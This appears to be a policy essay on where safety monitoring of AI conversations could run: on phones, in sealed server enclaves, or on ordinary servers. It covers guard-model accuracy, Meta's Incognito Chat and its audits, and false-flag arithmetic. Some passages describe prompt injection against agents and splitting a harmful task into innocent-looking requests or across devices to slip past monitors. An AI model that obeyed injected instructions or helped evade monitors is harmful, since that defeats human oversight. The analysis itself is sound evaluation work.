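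In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained several small models to imitate Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters. They tested the small models' accuracy on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. Many of the harmless prompts were chosen because they looked harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model flagged.

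| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5, retrained | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |

On a desktop processor, DistilBERT took 24 milliseconds per prompt and a compressed version of the Qwen model took 128. The gap between 3.8% and 4.8% is too small to mean much with 600 prompts, but the half-billion-parameter model did about as well on this test as one sixteen times its size. All three models missed roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts. The small Qwen model was weaker on self-harm, for which da Cruz Filho and colleagues had only about 1,300 training examples.

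These figures need a large qualification, because the test mostly measures whether a model recognises a request for dangerous material, which is a different skill from recognising that a person is in danger or is dangerous. Its categories cover instructions for violent acts or suicide, and encouragement of suicide. The man threatening his manager doesn't ask for instructions, and neither does someone who writes that they want to die.

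A model that reads written policies could look for "threats against a particular person" without new training. Small models can do this quite well. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a model with four billion parameters scored 88.2 on policies supplied when it ran, against 88.8 for a general model with 26 billion. The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Training for the task matters a lot. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a four-billion-parameter model trained to check compliance with written policies was right 90% of the time, while Llama Guard 3, with twice the parameters, was right 42% of the time.

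### Languages and fiction

Fedorov and colleagues compared their phone model with the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 in nine languages. The small model's false positive rate was 8.4% in English, against 4.0% for the large one. The rates were 13.0% and 3.4% in Vietnamese, and 12.1% and 4.8% in Indonesian. The small model's worst rate was 13.5%, in German, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little text online. These are 2024 results on Meta's own test data, and newer models are probably better. But anyone putting a small monitor on phones around the world would need to measure its false positive rate in each language, because it could be much higher than in English.

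Fiction is difficult because a novelist can describe a murder in the same words as someone planning one. da Cruz Filho and colleagues' test suggests that context helps. A simple program that scored prompts by the words and fragments in them wrongly flagged 25.2% of the harmless ones, more than six times the rate of the half-billion-parameter language model. But that model was trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. In a long role play, the user may have explained hundreds of messages ago that they and the assistant were writing a thriller, and a monitor that read only the latest 128 tokens would miss the explanation.

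### Long conversations

Pramod and colleagues tested how well monitors catch harm that shows only when several messages are read together. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. In one group, a user split a harmful job into three to thirteen requests that each looked innocent. Some monitors saw one of the assistant's messages at a time, while others saw everything up to the current message. The table gives the share of harmful transcripts each model caught with its threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

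| Model | One message at a time | Whole conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 70% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 84% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (server only) | 90% | 97% |

A model small enough to run on a phone did better than GPT-5.6 Luna when the small model read the whole conversation and Luna read one message at a time. This is encouraging for local monitoring, because the whole conversation is already on the phone.

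Reading all of it takes a lot of computation, however. Each time a new message arrived, the Qwen models reread the transcript, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and gave a score. They did this five times so the researchers could average the scores. At 30 tokens per second, five answers of 60 tokens each would take ten seconds to write. In one test in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model on a phone's graphics processor read about 190 tokens per second, so a conversation of 6,000 tokens would take about half a minute to read. Software can avoid most of the rereading by keeping its intermediate calculations in memory. It could also check less often or skip the averaging, but Pramod and colleagues' results don't show how much accuracy would be lost.

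The 10% allowance is also generous. When Pramod and colleagues lowered it to 2%, they found no usable threshold for five of the six main combinations of monitor and task they had run on Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model. Those monitors gave top scores to so many harmless transcripts that they could stay under 2% only by flagging nothing. Even at 2%, a monitor that checked everyone would wrongly flag a huge number of people.

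Small guard models did much worse in other tests. In *StepGuard* (2026), three guard models with seven or eight billion parameters had average F1 scores between 16 and 33 on long records of agents at work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 84. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 60% of unsafe records from one agent system and 34% from another. A general model with 397 billion parameters caught 88% and 79%. Yet Pramod and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of their split-up requests, or 89% with a written policy suited to the test. The threshold probably explains part of the difference, since they set it to use the full 10% allowance. The material also differs, and most guard models were trained on short exchanges.

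Small models fall further behind when the monitor has to judge the assistant's behavior. Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the assistant reads, such as an email, and the assistant obeys them. They asked the monitors to judge only what the assistant was doing. The two-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 46% of these cases and the four-billion-parameter model caught 73%, compared with 97% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

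Pramod and colleagues also created transcripts in which the assistant refused at the first sign of harm. On nearly every model, monitors that judged the intent of the whole conversation still flagged at least 82% of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because the assistant did nothing wrong. If a monitor is meant to find dangerous users, however, many of the flags might be correct, since a refused request can still show what the user wanted. A designer therefore has to decide whether the monitor should detect harmful assistant behavior or dangerous users before measuring its error rate.

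A language model wrote all of these transcripts, and they are about fraud, hacking and similar jobs. They are useful for comparing models, but not for establishing how well a monitor on a phone would interpret a month of conversations with someone who is becoming desperate.

### What one device cannot see

A provider's server can detect that hundreds of accounts have asked for the same scam letter in one afternoon, while a monitor on one phone has only a single person's request for help with a letter. A server can also link a banned user to a new account by comparing payment details or writing habits across all its customers, but a local monitor cannot link an account on the phone with one on a library computer. If devices shared data to solve this, information about conversations would leave the device again. Someone could also prevent either monitor from detecting the whole of a harmful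 job by dividing it between two devices or two companies' assistants.

If nothing leaves the phone, developers also lose feedback they could use to improve the monitor. Abelson and colleagues point out that people who review flagged material on servers settle hard cases, and that their decisions also help train the scanning models and adapt them to new kinds of abuse. Without that review, nobody at the company learns that the monitor keeps flagging song lyrics, for example. The company also has to guess which threshold to use for flagging. Pramod and colleagues could see how many harmless transcripts each threshold would flag, but a provider that cannot read its users' conversations has to rely on volunteers or invented examples, and real users may write quite differently.

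### The monitor's own records

Recall shows how hard it is to protect a record of private activity on the owner's machine. Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024 after the security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that it kept screenshots in an unencrypted database, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Hagenah released a tool, TotalRecall, to demonstrate the weakness.

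Microsoft then rebuilt the way Recall stores screenshots. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a system that is off until the user turns it on, encrypts every screenshot and ties the keys to a security chip in the PC. Recall decrypts and searches the screenshots inside an enclave, an isolated area of memory that even the PC's administrator cannot read. The user must verify their identity by face, fingerprint or PIN, and a filter tries to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025.

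In 2026 Hagenah extracted the data again without breaking the encryption. Recall has to show the screenshots to the user, and the program that displays them runs outside the enclave. Hagenah's new tool inserts its own code into that program, waits for the user to log in to Recall, and copies what the enclave releases. It needs no special privileges, so malicious software running under the user's account could do the same. Hagenah described the enclave as strong but the software around it as weak. He could also delete Recall's data and extract some screenshots without logging in to Recall.

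Hagenah reported this on 6 March 2026. On 3 April Microsoft closed the case, replying that the behaviour fell within Recall's documented security design. That reply is partly fair, because Microsoft had already called the display program untrusted in its 2024 description, and malicious software running as the user can do a great deal of damage anyway. But Microsoft also wrote in that description that the design would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with a user's login, and TechSpot uses almost the same words for what Hagenah's tool does.

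Recall's future is uncertain. The University of Pennsylvania has strongly urged its administrators to disable it, according to GeekWire. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it in September 2026. Microsoft is also testing an app that saves only what the user selects, whereas Recall records automatically (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). Yet according to *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, Microsoft apparently plans to offer Recall more widely after making some changes.

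A monitor for AI conversations would have the same weakness if it let users look back through their flags, because it would have to decrypt the list to display it. The simplest protection is to show the warning without saving it. That works for a single alarming message, but not for danger that builds up over weeks, which the monitor can detect only if it has some record of earlier conversations. It could reread the app's own chat history, if the user hasn't deleted it, or keep a running score, which would reveal fairly little. It could also keep a written summary of the user's most worrying remarks, but that might be the most sensitive file on the phone, and deleting the chat would have to delete it too.

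## Could the checking run in sealed server hardware instead?

An assistant's model usually runs on a server, so the provider could put both the model and the check in an enclave, the kind of isolated memory that Recall uses on a PC. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps the key from the server's operating system and administrators, so the provider cannot read what the enclave processes. Enclaves are the main alternative to checking on the device, and they would not require hundreds of millions of phones to run a guard model.

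Meta (2026) announced the best-known example, Incognito Chat, on 13 May 2026. It is a mode of Meta AI, the company's assistant, available in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call it the first mass-market chatbot mode of this kind. It handles only text and uses Private Processing, a system Meta had already built to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. On 19 August, Meta's launch page still described the mode as rolling out, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*.

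### The path of a request

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised 20 October 2026) describes what happens when someone sends a message.

The app obtains an anonymous credential, a token showing that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by the internet infrastructure company Fastly. The relay removes the user's internet address and forwards the rest, which it cannot decrypt. Meta's gateway checks the token and picks a server without learning who is asking, so someone who had secretly taken over one server could not steer a particular person's messages to it.

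Before the phone sends any of the conversation, it checks the server by remote attestation. The phone sends a fresh random number, and the server's AMD processor returns a signed report containing that number and a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software loaded in the enclave. The phone verifies the signature and checks that Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, has recorded the measurement in a log. If any check fails, the phone doesn't connect.

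The phone waits until then to send the message, encrypted with a key it shares only with the enclave. A program inside the enclave passes the text to one or more models and returns an encrypted reply. The enclave keeps nothing afterwards, so the phone has to resend the conversation so far with every new message.

Some features, however, skip the relay once the gateway has picked a server, which can show Meta the user's internet address but not the text. Web searches leave the enclave unencrypted and pass through Meta to a search company. Meta allows at most five searches per prompt and does not attach the user's identity, but each search can be up to 100 characters, which is long enough to include a name and a diagnosis. Users can see the searches and turn them off.

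### What happens to a dangerous message

Christakis and Swire describe two kinds of check inside the enclave. Meta has trained the assistant's model to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers can trigger a refusal even if the model would have answered. Either way, the enclave sends out an encrypted reply, and Meta never receives the request, the classifier's verdict or the refusal. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the assistant will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely", according to Good Morning America.

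It is not clear which classifiers Meta runs now. Christakis and Swire name Llama Guard 2, Code Shield and CyberSec Eval 2, but their source is a Meta post about Llama 3, which is older than Muse Spark, the model they say powers Incognito Chat. CyberSec Eval 2 is also a set of tests for models, not a filter for conversations. Meta names no classifiers in the October white paper. It says only that some models may classify their inputs, and that it hides how much data goes to them because an observer might infer the result from the volume.

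The drawback of this privacy is that nobody can follow up on a dangerous conversation. If the Tumbler Ridge killer had used such a mode in June 2025, the assistant might have refused to answer, but staff would have had no flagged account to review or ban. If the man in Palm Beach County had used one, the provider could not have warned the FBI about him. Christakis and Swire also point out that a company that cannot read conversations may be harder to hold liable for them, a question covered in the section on the law.

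Product faults also become harder to find. Jungco reports in *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* that Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, supports keeping questions to an AI private but worries about accountability for the answers. Meta would probably learn that the assistant had encouraged someone to hurt themselves only if the user chose to share the conversation.

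The enclave also keeps no memory between sessions. It can check a whole conversation because the phone sends all of it, but locking the phone ends the session and removes its context. If someone describes a plan over six evenings, the enclave checks each evening's session without the context of the earlier ones. Anthropic has dealt with this problem for its strongest models by storing the text. Under a policy it announced in July 2026, it can keep sessions for 30 days, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026).

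OpenAI is trying something between the two for businesses that build on its models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, software that looks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity but not the text, while the customer receives the full alert. The exception is images flagged as possible child abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to review.

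On-device checking is a surveillance channel if the person typing has not agreed to it, because a flag still leaves the device. Meta could build the same channel into a sealed server enclave. Remote attestation shows which program the enclave is running, but that program could be one that reports people.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, and explains several in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The worrying ones would have let an attacker get round the enclave while the phone still received a valid attestation:

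- The enclave loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement. A dishonest Meta employee could have added a setting that loaded extra code and copied every message to another server.
- The measurement also left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is present. The software managing the server could have listed a fake device with permission to read the enclave's memory.
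- The attestation contained no random number from the phone. Someone who broke into one enclave once and stole its keys could have replayed its old attestation indefinitely, from a fake server anywhere in the world.

Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix eight others, of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. Christakis and Swire say Meta dealt with all eight high-severity issues. Trail of Bits blames the implementation for the flaws and thinks enclaves can work, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes. I find the audit reassuring about Meta's diligence but less so about attestation, because a user's phone could not have detected any of these flaws.

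The other firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the message-summarisation service, according to Christakis and Swire. It confirmed from the source code that the service kept no messages. It also noted that users' anonymity depends on the relay staying independent, because Fastly and Meta could identify users if they pooled their information. NCC Group's report contains 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

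NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) is dated 27 August 2025, a day after Trail of Bits delivered the final version of its report. Both audits therefore ended more than eight months before Meta announced Incognito Chat. NCC Group (2025) warned that the code it examined might differ from the code used when the summarisation service launched. It did not examine Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA, which the system relies on. Meta releases a new version of the enclave's base software every week, so an audit goes out of date quickly.

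### Attacks on the hardware

Some attacks don't need a software bug. Christakis and Swire cite TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory chips to record the encrypted data. The encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled output each time, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which rules out a distant hacker but not a corrupt technician or the company that owns the building.

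Trail of Bits says that AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks. To counter them, Meta guards its data centres, encrypts the processor's memory and publishes a log of the machines allowed to take part, so that an attacker cannot pass off a tampered server elsewhere as one of Meta's. The relay also helps, because a tampered machine would receive messages from random users rather than a chosen target.

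The graphics chips that run the models are a weaker point. According to Meta's white paper, the chips' memory is not encrypted, and neither is the data that passes between chips when a model runs on several. Meta relies partly on the speed of these connections and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them, which might not stop a well-funded government.

An enclave is still a big improvement on an ordinary server. It stops employees from browsing conversations, and a court order for last year's chats would produce nothing. It offers less protection against a company that is willing, or secretly compelled, to tamper with its own machines.

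### Have other companies followed?

Apple had the idea first with Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, which handles requests from Apple's AI features that need a server. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* calls it the clearest analogue to Meta's system. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs on its own AI chips. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source alternative, criticises Google's system as hard to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor a finished program for outsiders to inspect. *OpenPcc* also describes Anthropic's white paper on enclaves as only a high-level overview.

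OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have offered ordinary users an equivalent of Incognito Chat by early December 2026. OpenAI has come closest to promising one. It was considering encryption for temporary chats in August 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). That November it put "client-side encryption" on its long-term roadmap, saying this would help make conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI".

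In the same statement, OpenAI said that automated systems might escalate threats to life and other serious cases to a small team of human reviewers. OpenAI can keep both promises only if the software sends some conversations to the reviewers, which makes those conversations accessible. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) also found it unclear whether OpenAI meant to encrypt messages during processing or only the stored history.

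Since then, ChatGPT has let users lock chosen chats with a PIN. This hides the chats from the history and search on the user's screen, but does not change how OpenAI stores them or uses them for training (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*).

Businesses are getting more protection. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which runs its models in attested hardware, with a small group of customers (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026). Anthropic announced a different arrangement in September. It stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, and automated monitoring sends its findings straight to the customer, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*, 2026). That protects the business from Anthropic, but if the person typing is an employee, the employer receives the findings.

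In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists some remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals look especially awkward. A user whom the software has wrongly cut off cannot ask the company to review the conversation, because the company never had it.

### Is it end-to-end encryption?

The provider is normally one end of a chat with an AI. Christakis and Swire argue that an enclave moves this end from the company as a whole to a sealed machine in its data centre. They consider this the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption, but not the same thing, because it depends on the chip maker, the relay and the enclave's code.

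*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) offers a stricter standard. The paper is about AI features that process private messages between people, such as summaries. It defines end-to-end confidentiality as a guarantee that only the sender and the intended recipients can learn anything about a message's content, including anything derived from it, even whether it contains a certain word. A flag is derived from the content, so a monitor that sends a company the flag "violent threat" breaks the guarantee whether it runs on a phone or in an enclave, even if it sends none of the conversation itself.

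Knodel and colleagues conclude that using encrypted messages to train a shared model is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. Other processing may be compatible, but should happen on the user's device whenever possible. If it happens elsewhere, third parties must be unable to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the system may use it only to fulfil that user's requests. They also say companies should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content by default. They recommend that AI features generally be off until the user turns them on.

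A check that only shapes the assistant's reply arguably meets the condition about the user's own requests, because it is part of producing the answer the user asked for. A check meant to identify dangerous people does not meet it, because it serves somebody else. This distinction is also useful for local monitors, though Knodel and colleagues did not draw it for that purpose.

They also object that Incognito Chat is a separate mode that people have to choose, and choosing it could come to look suspicious. Encryption protects dissidents and journalists best when everyone has it, because then nobody stands out by using it.

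### Device, enclave or ordinary server

The table compares the three places where a check could run. The first column assumes that the assistant also runs on the device.

| | User's device | Enclave | Ordinary server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the conversation | The user, and anyone who can unlock or infect the device | Only the user, unless someone defeats the enclave's software or hardware | The provider, and anyone who can compel it or break in |
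| Who can alter the check | Whoever supplies updates, and a user with enough skill | The provider, but each new version must appear in a log | The provider, at any time |
| Who can inspect the check | Anyone, if the company publishes it | In Meta's case, approved researchers can inspect the code but not the models | The provider, and anyone it lets in |
| How strong a model it can run | Up to about four billion parameters on a recent phone | A full-sized server model | A full-sized server model |

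Meta's enclave makes it easier for outsiders to detect a change in who receives flags than a change in what gets flagged. Code that sent flags to the police would have to be in the programs that Meta releases to approved researchers, who might find it. But Meta keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) private and logs only their fingerprints. If it retrained a classifier to look for political speech, outsiders could see that something had changed but not what, much as with the root hash in Apple's plan for photos. They would also have to trust Cloudflare's record, because it lacks the mathematical structure that lets anyone check a log for altered entries.

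Meta is more open about a check that runs on phones, a WhatsApp feature that looks for scams (Meta, 2026). The company publishes the model's weights so that researchers can confirm it was built only for scams, and logs every version before release. It also says it cannot send a special model to one user. Meta has commercial reasons to keep the weights of its main assistant secret, but these apply much less to a small safety classifier. Meta could publish the classifier, the threshold and any written policy while keeping the assistant private.

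Where the check should run depends mostly on where the assistant runs. If the assistant runs in an enclave, checking the conversation there exposes it to nobody new and allows a much stronger model than a phone could hold. If the assistant runs on the phone, sending every conversation to a data centre just for checking would add all the risks described above. A phone also has an advantage when danger builds up slowly over several conversations, because it can keep the earlier ones, which an enclave like Meta's discards.

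## How many innocent people would be flagged?

Wherever a monitor runs, it will misjudge some conversations. Even a tiny error rate can mean a great many mistakes, because an assistant may have a billion users, very few of whom are planning to hurt anyone. Anyone who has to act on flags needs to know the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on three numbers:

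- the base rate (*b*), the share of users who are true cases
- the detection rate (*d*), the share of true cases that the monitor flags
- the false positive rate (*f*), the share of harmless users that the monitor flags

Precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction is the correct flags, and the bottom is all the flags, right and wrong.

### Checking a billion people once

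Suppose a monitor checks one billion users once, and one in 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, is planning an attack. With a 90% detection rate, the monitor flags 9,000 of them. If its false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, it also flags about a million people who are not planning an attack, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The table gives the results for other rates, with one billion users and 90% detection.

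| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.15% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,350,000 | 998,500 | 57% |

Anderson thought a filter for a large messaging service would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and even at that rate slightly more than half the flags are wrong. Catching more of the dangerous people would barely improve precision. If the monitor in the first row caught all 10,000, its precision would rise from 0.9% to 1%.

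Small guard models have false positive rates far above such rates. The half-billion-parameter model from da Cruz Filho and colleagues has a rate of 3.8%, which would mean 38 million wrong flags here. Ordinary users would probably trigger it less often than the test prompts did, but the rate would have to fall by a factor of 3,800 to reach 1 in 100,000.

Proving that a monitor has reached such a rate is also hard. Under the statistical "rule of three", a developer who tests a monitor on *n* harmless items and gets no false alarms can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Zero false alarms on da Cruz Filho and colleagues' 600 harmless prompts would show only that the rate was below 1 in 200.

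The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption. The real share of users who are planning an attack could be much lower, which would reduce precision. The results also depend on counting only people who are really planning violence as true cases. Someone who types a threat in anger but has no plan to act on it therefore counts as a wrong flag, even if the monitor correctly identified the message as a threat.

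### A more common danger

Suicidal intent is far more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 150 times the base rate assumed for attacks. With the same detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 57% of flags would be correct (last row of the table).

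Whether 57% is good enough depends on what is done about the people flagged. Sending the police to all 2.35 million would be indefensible, but showing them a helpline number would be reasonable, because 1.35 million might need it and it would barely inconvenience the other million.

Precision falls if the monitor judges single messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A monitor that caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others would be right about only 31% of the messages it flagged.

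These base rates are uncertain too, because OpenAI finds the conversations with an imperfect detector. It warns that they are so rare that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. For example, a detector that caught 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless users would flag 0.15% of all users if the true share were just under 0.06%. OpenAI does not give its detector's false positive rate or say whether it corrected the estimate for such errors.

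### How errors add up

A monitor on a phone would check the same person again and again. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, and each user has 20 of them a week, or 1,040 a year. If the errors are independent, about 9.9% of users would be wrongly flagged at least once a year (1 − 0.9999^1,040), or about 99 million people among a billion users. To bring the yearly figure down to one user in 1,000, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

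Repetition also helps the monitor catch real cases. If someone has five alarming conversations and the monitor has only a 50% chance of catching each, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one, again assuming independence. A designer could therefore set a strict threshold, miss many individual conversations and still find most people who repeatedly show signs of danger. This wouldn't help catch someone who mentions a plan only once.

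### Why several matches prove less with text

As in Apple's plan for photos, a text monitor could require several matches before notifying a recipient, such as three flags in a year. In the example above, if the errors were independent, that threshold would cut the number of harmless people reported from about 99 million to about 170,000.

A text monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent, because they come from what people habitually write about. A crime novelist may ask about poisons one week and stab wounds the next, and a nurse may ask about overdoses all year. The monitor wrongly flags them for the same reason each time, so a third flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

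Suppose instead that the monitor makes the same total number of errors, but they all fall on 1% of users. These 10 million people would each have about 1 conversation in 100 wrongly flagged, or ten a year, and 99.8% of them would reach three flags. The rule would report almost 10 million harmless people, nearly sixty times as many as with independent errors. Real errors probably fall somewhere between these two extremes, so anyone who quotes a tiny error rate for a multiple-match rule should show how the errors cluster. Letting users tell the monitor that they write crime novels would prevent many false alarms, but someone planning a murder could make the same claim.

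### What police find in automated reports

OpenAI has not published how often its flags for violence are correct, so the best evidence from real use concerns child abuse material. Police forces outside the United States have counted how many of the reports they receive from NCMEC were of any use.

Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law (BMI, BKA und UBSKM, 2025). In 2023, 89,336 reports were relevant, also just over half (Bundestag, 2025). heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA forwarded about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities. One case may combine several reports, so this figure probably understates how many reports were useful.

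The proportion had hardly changed by the summer of 2026. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, Meister (2026) writes that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, about half of which were irrelevant to criminal law.

The Swiss figures are worse. According to the Swiss Federal Council's report *Massnahmen zur Bekämpfung von sexueller Gewalt an Kindern im Internet* (2023), the federal police office, fedpol, received 12,737 NCMEC reports in 2022. It could not use about 71% of them because of their content, which was mostly legal material, such as adults who looked younger than they were or children in modelling contests. Technical problems made another 6% unusable. Fedpol forwarded 20% to the cantons, which handle prosecutions, but has no exact figures on how many proceedings followed.

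Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022). They marked 852 (20%) as child abuse material and 471 (11%) as definitely not. The innocent pictures included children playing on a beach. Of the remaining referrals, the police could not determine the person's age in 506 and put 606 "below the threshold", a term they did not explain to the council. They described only 409 referrals as actionable.

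These countries count in different ways, and an irrelevant report is not always a software error. A picture can break an American law or a company's rules and still be legal in Switzerland. Some reports also come from members of the public. But the figures give a realistic range for precision when reports reach the police, from about a fifth to a half.

They also show that a low error rate can still overwhelm the people who receive the reports. Germany's 99,375 irrelevant reports in 2024 amount to about one for every 840 residents. People there share enormous numbers of pictures, and the software and the company reviewers must have passed nearly all of them correctly, yet BKA staff had to sort through more than 270 irrelevant reports a day. Bursts of automated reports can make this worse. Kinderschutz Schweiz, a Swiss child-protection charity, runs a hotline for suspicious web addresses.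 Reports to it rose to 4,472 in 2024, then fell to 2,432 the next year. The charity attributes much of the rise to a temporary wave of automated reports. Fedpol checked the reported content and found it irrelevant to criminal law.

A monitor looking for threats in conversations would probably do worse than these image systems. It would have no list of known threats to match against, and if it reported directly from the phone, no company employee would review the flag first.

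### What a wrong flag can cost

The father in Anderson's example was not the only one. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* quotes the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill on two fathers who permanently lost their Google accounts over medical photographs of their toddlers, although the police found no crime. In both cases, an algorithm flagged the pictures and human moderators judged that they broke Google's rules.

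One of the fathers, whom the newspaper calls Mark, lost his Google account in February 2021, along with his emails, contacts, pictures of his son's first years and his Google phone plan. The police investigation lasted nearly ten months, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*.

Mark learned of the investigation in December, when he received an envelope with copies of the search warrants that the San Francisco police had served on Google and his internet provider. After a flag about a few medical pictures, an investigator had asked for everything in his Google account, including his searches, location history and messages, and every document, photo and video he had stored there (the Times, quoted in Max Frequency, *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor*, 2022). A wrong flag on a conversation with an AI could lead to an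 equally broad request, even if the monitor had sent only the category.

Google made more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts as a result, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). The two known mistakes among those accounts are weak evidence of the error rate, because most people in the fathers' position would have good reason not to contact a newspaper. Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought such cases might be more common than they appeared.

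Clearing someone does not necessarily remove them from police files. The Irish police kept the email address, screen name and internet address attached to every referral, including those about children on beaches. In a written answer obtained by ICCL, they admitted that there might be no legal basis for keeping these details in clearly innocent cases. When the story became public, they defended the practice in a statement quoted in The Gist's *The Sandcastle Files*. They said that they create no crime record in such cases and that nobody suffers any impact, but also that they may use the material as intelligence in future investigations. That use is hard to reconcile with the claim of no impact, because a person whose name comes up again would already have an entry in a file of suspected child abusers, even if that file kept the innocent cases separate.

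### Who bears the errors

People whose work or troubles involve the subjects the monitor looks for are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. They include novelists, nurses, parents of sick children, criminal defence lawyers, and survivors of abuse who describe what someone did to them. Some of these people have the most to gain from a private conversation with an assistant, and a survivor who receives a warning about abusive content may well stop talking.

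Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, told Meister that the irrelevant reports to the BKA intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular, whom the scanning is meant to protect.

The rate of false flags can also vary by language. Fedorov and colleagues' phone-sized guard model wrongly flagged Vietnamese text about one and a half times as often as English. Vietnamese has tens of millions of speakers, and developers would probably have less training text and fewer harmless test conversations in a language with far fewer. By the rule of three, a company promising a false-flag rate below 1 in 100,000 in every language would need some 300,000 harmless conversations in each. It would also need reviewers who understood each language, including its jokes and insults.

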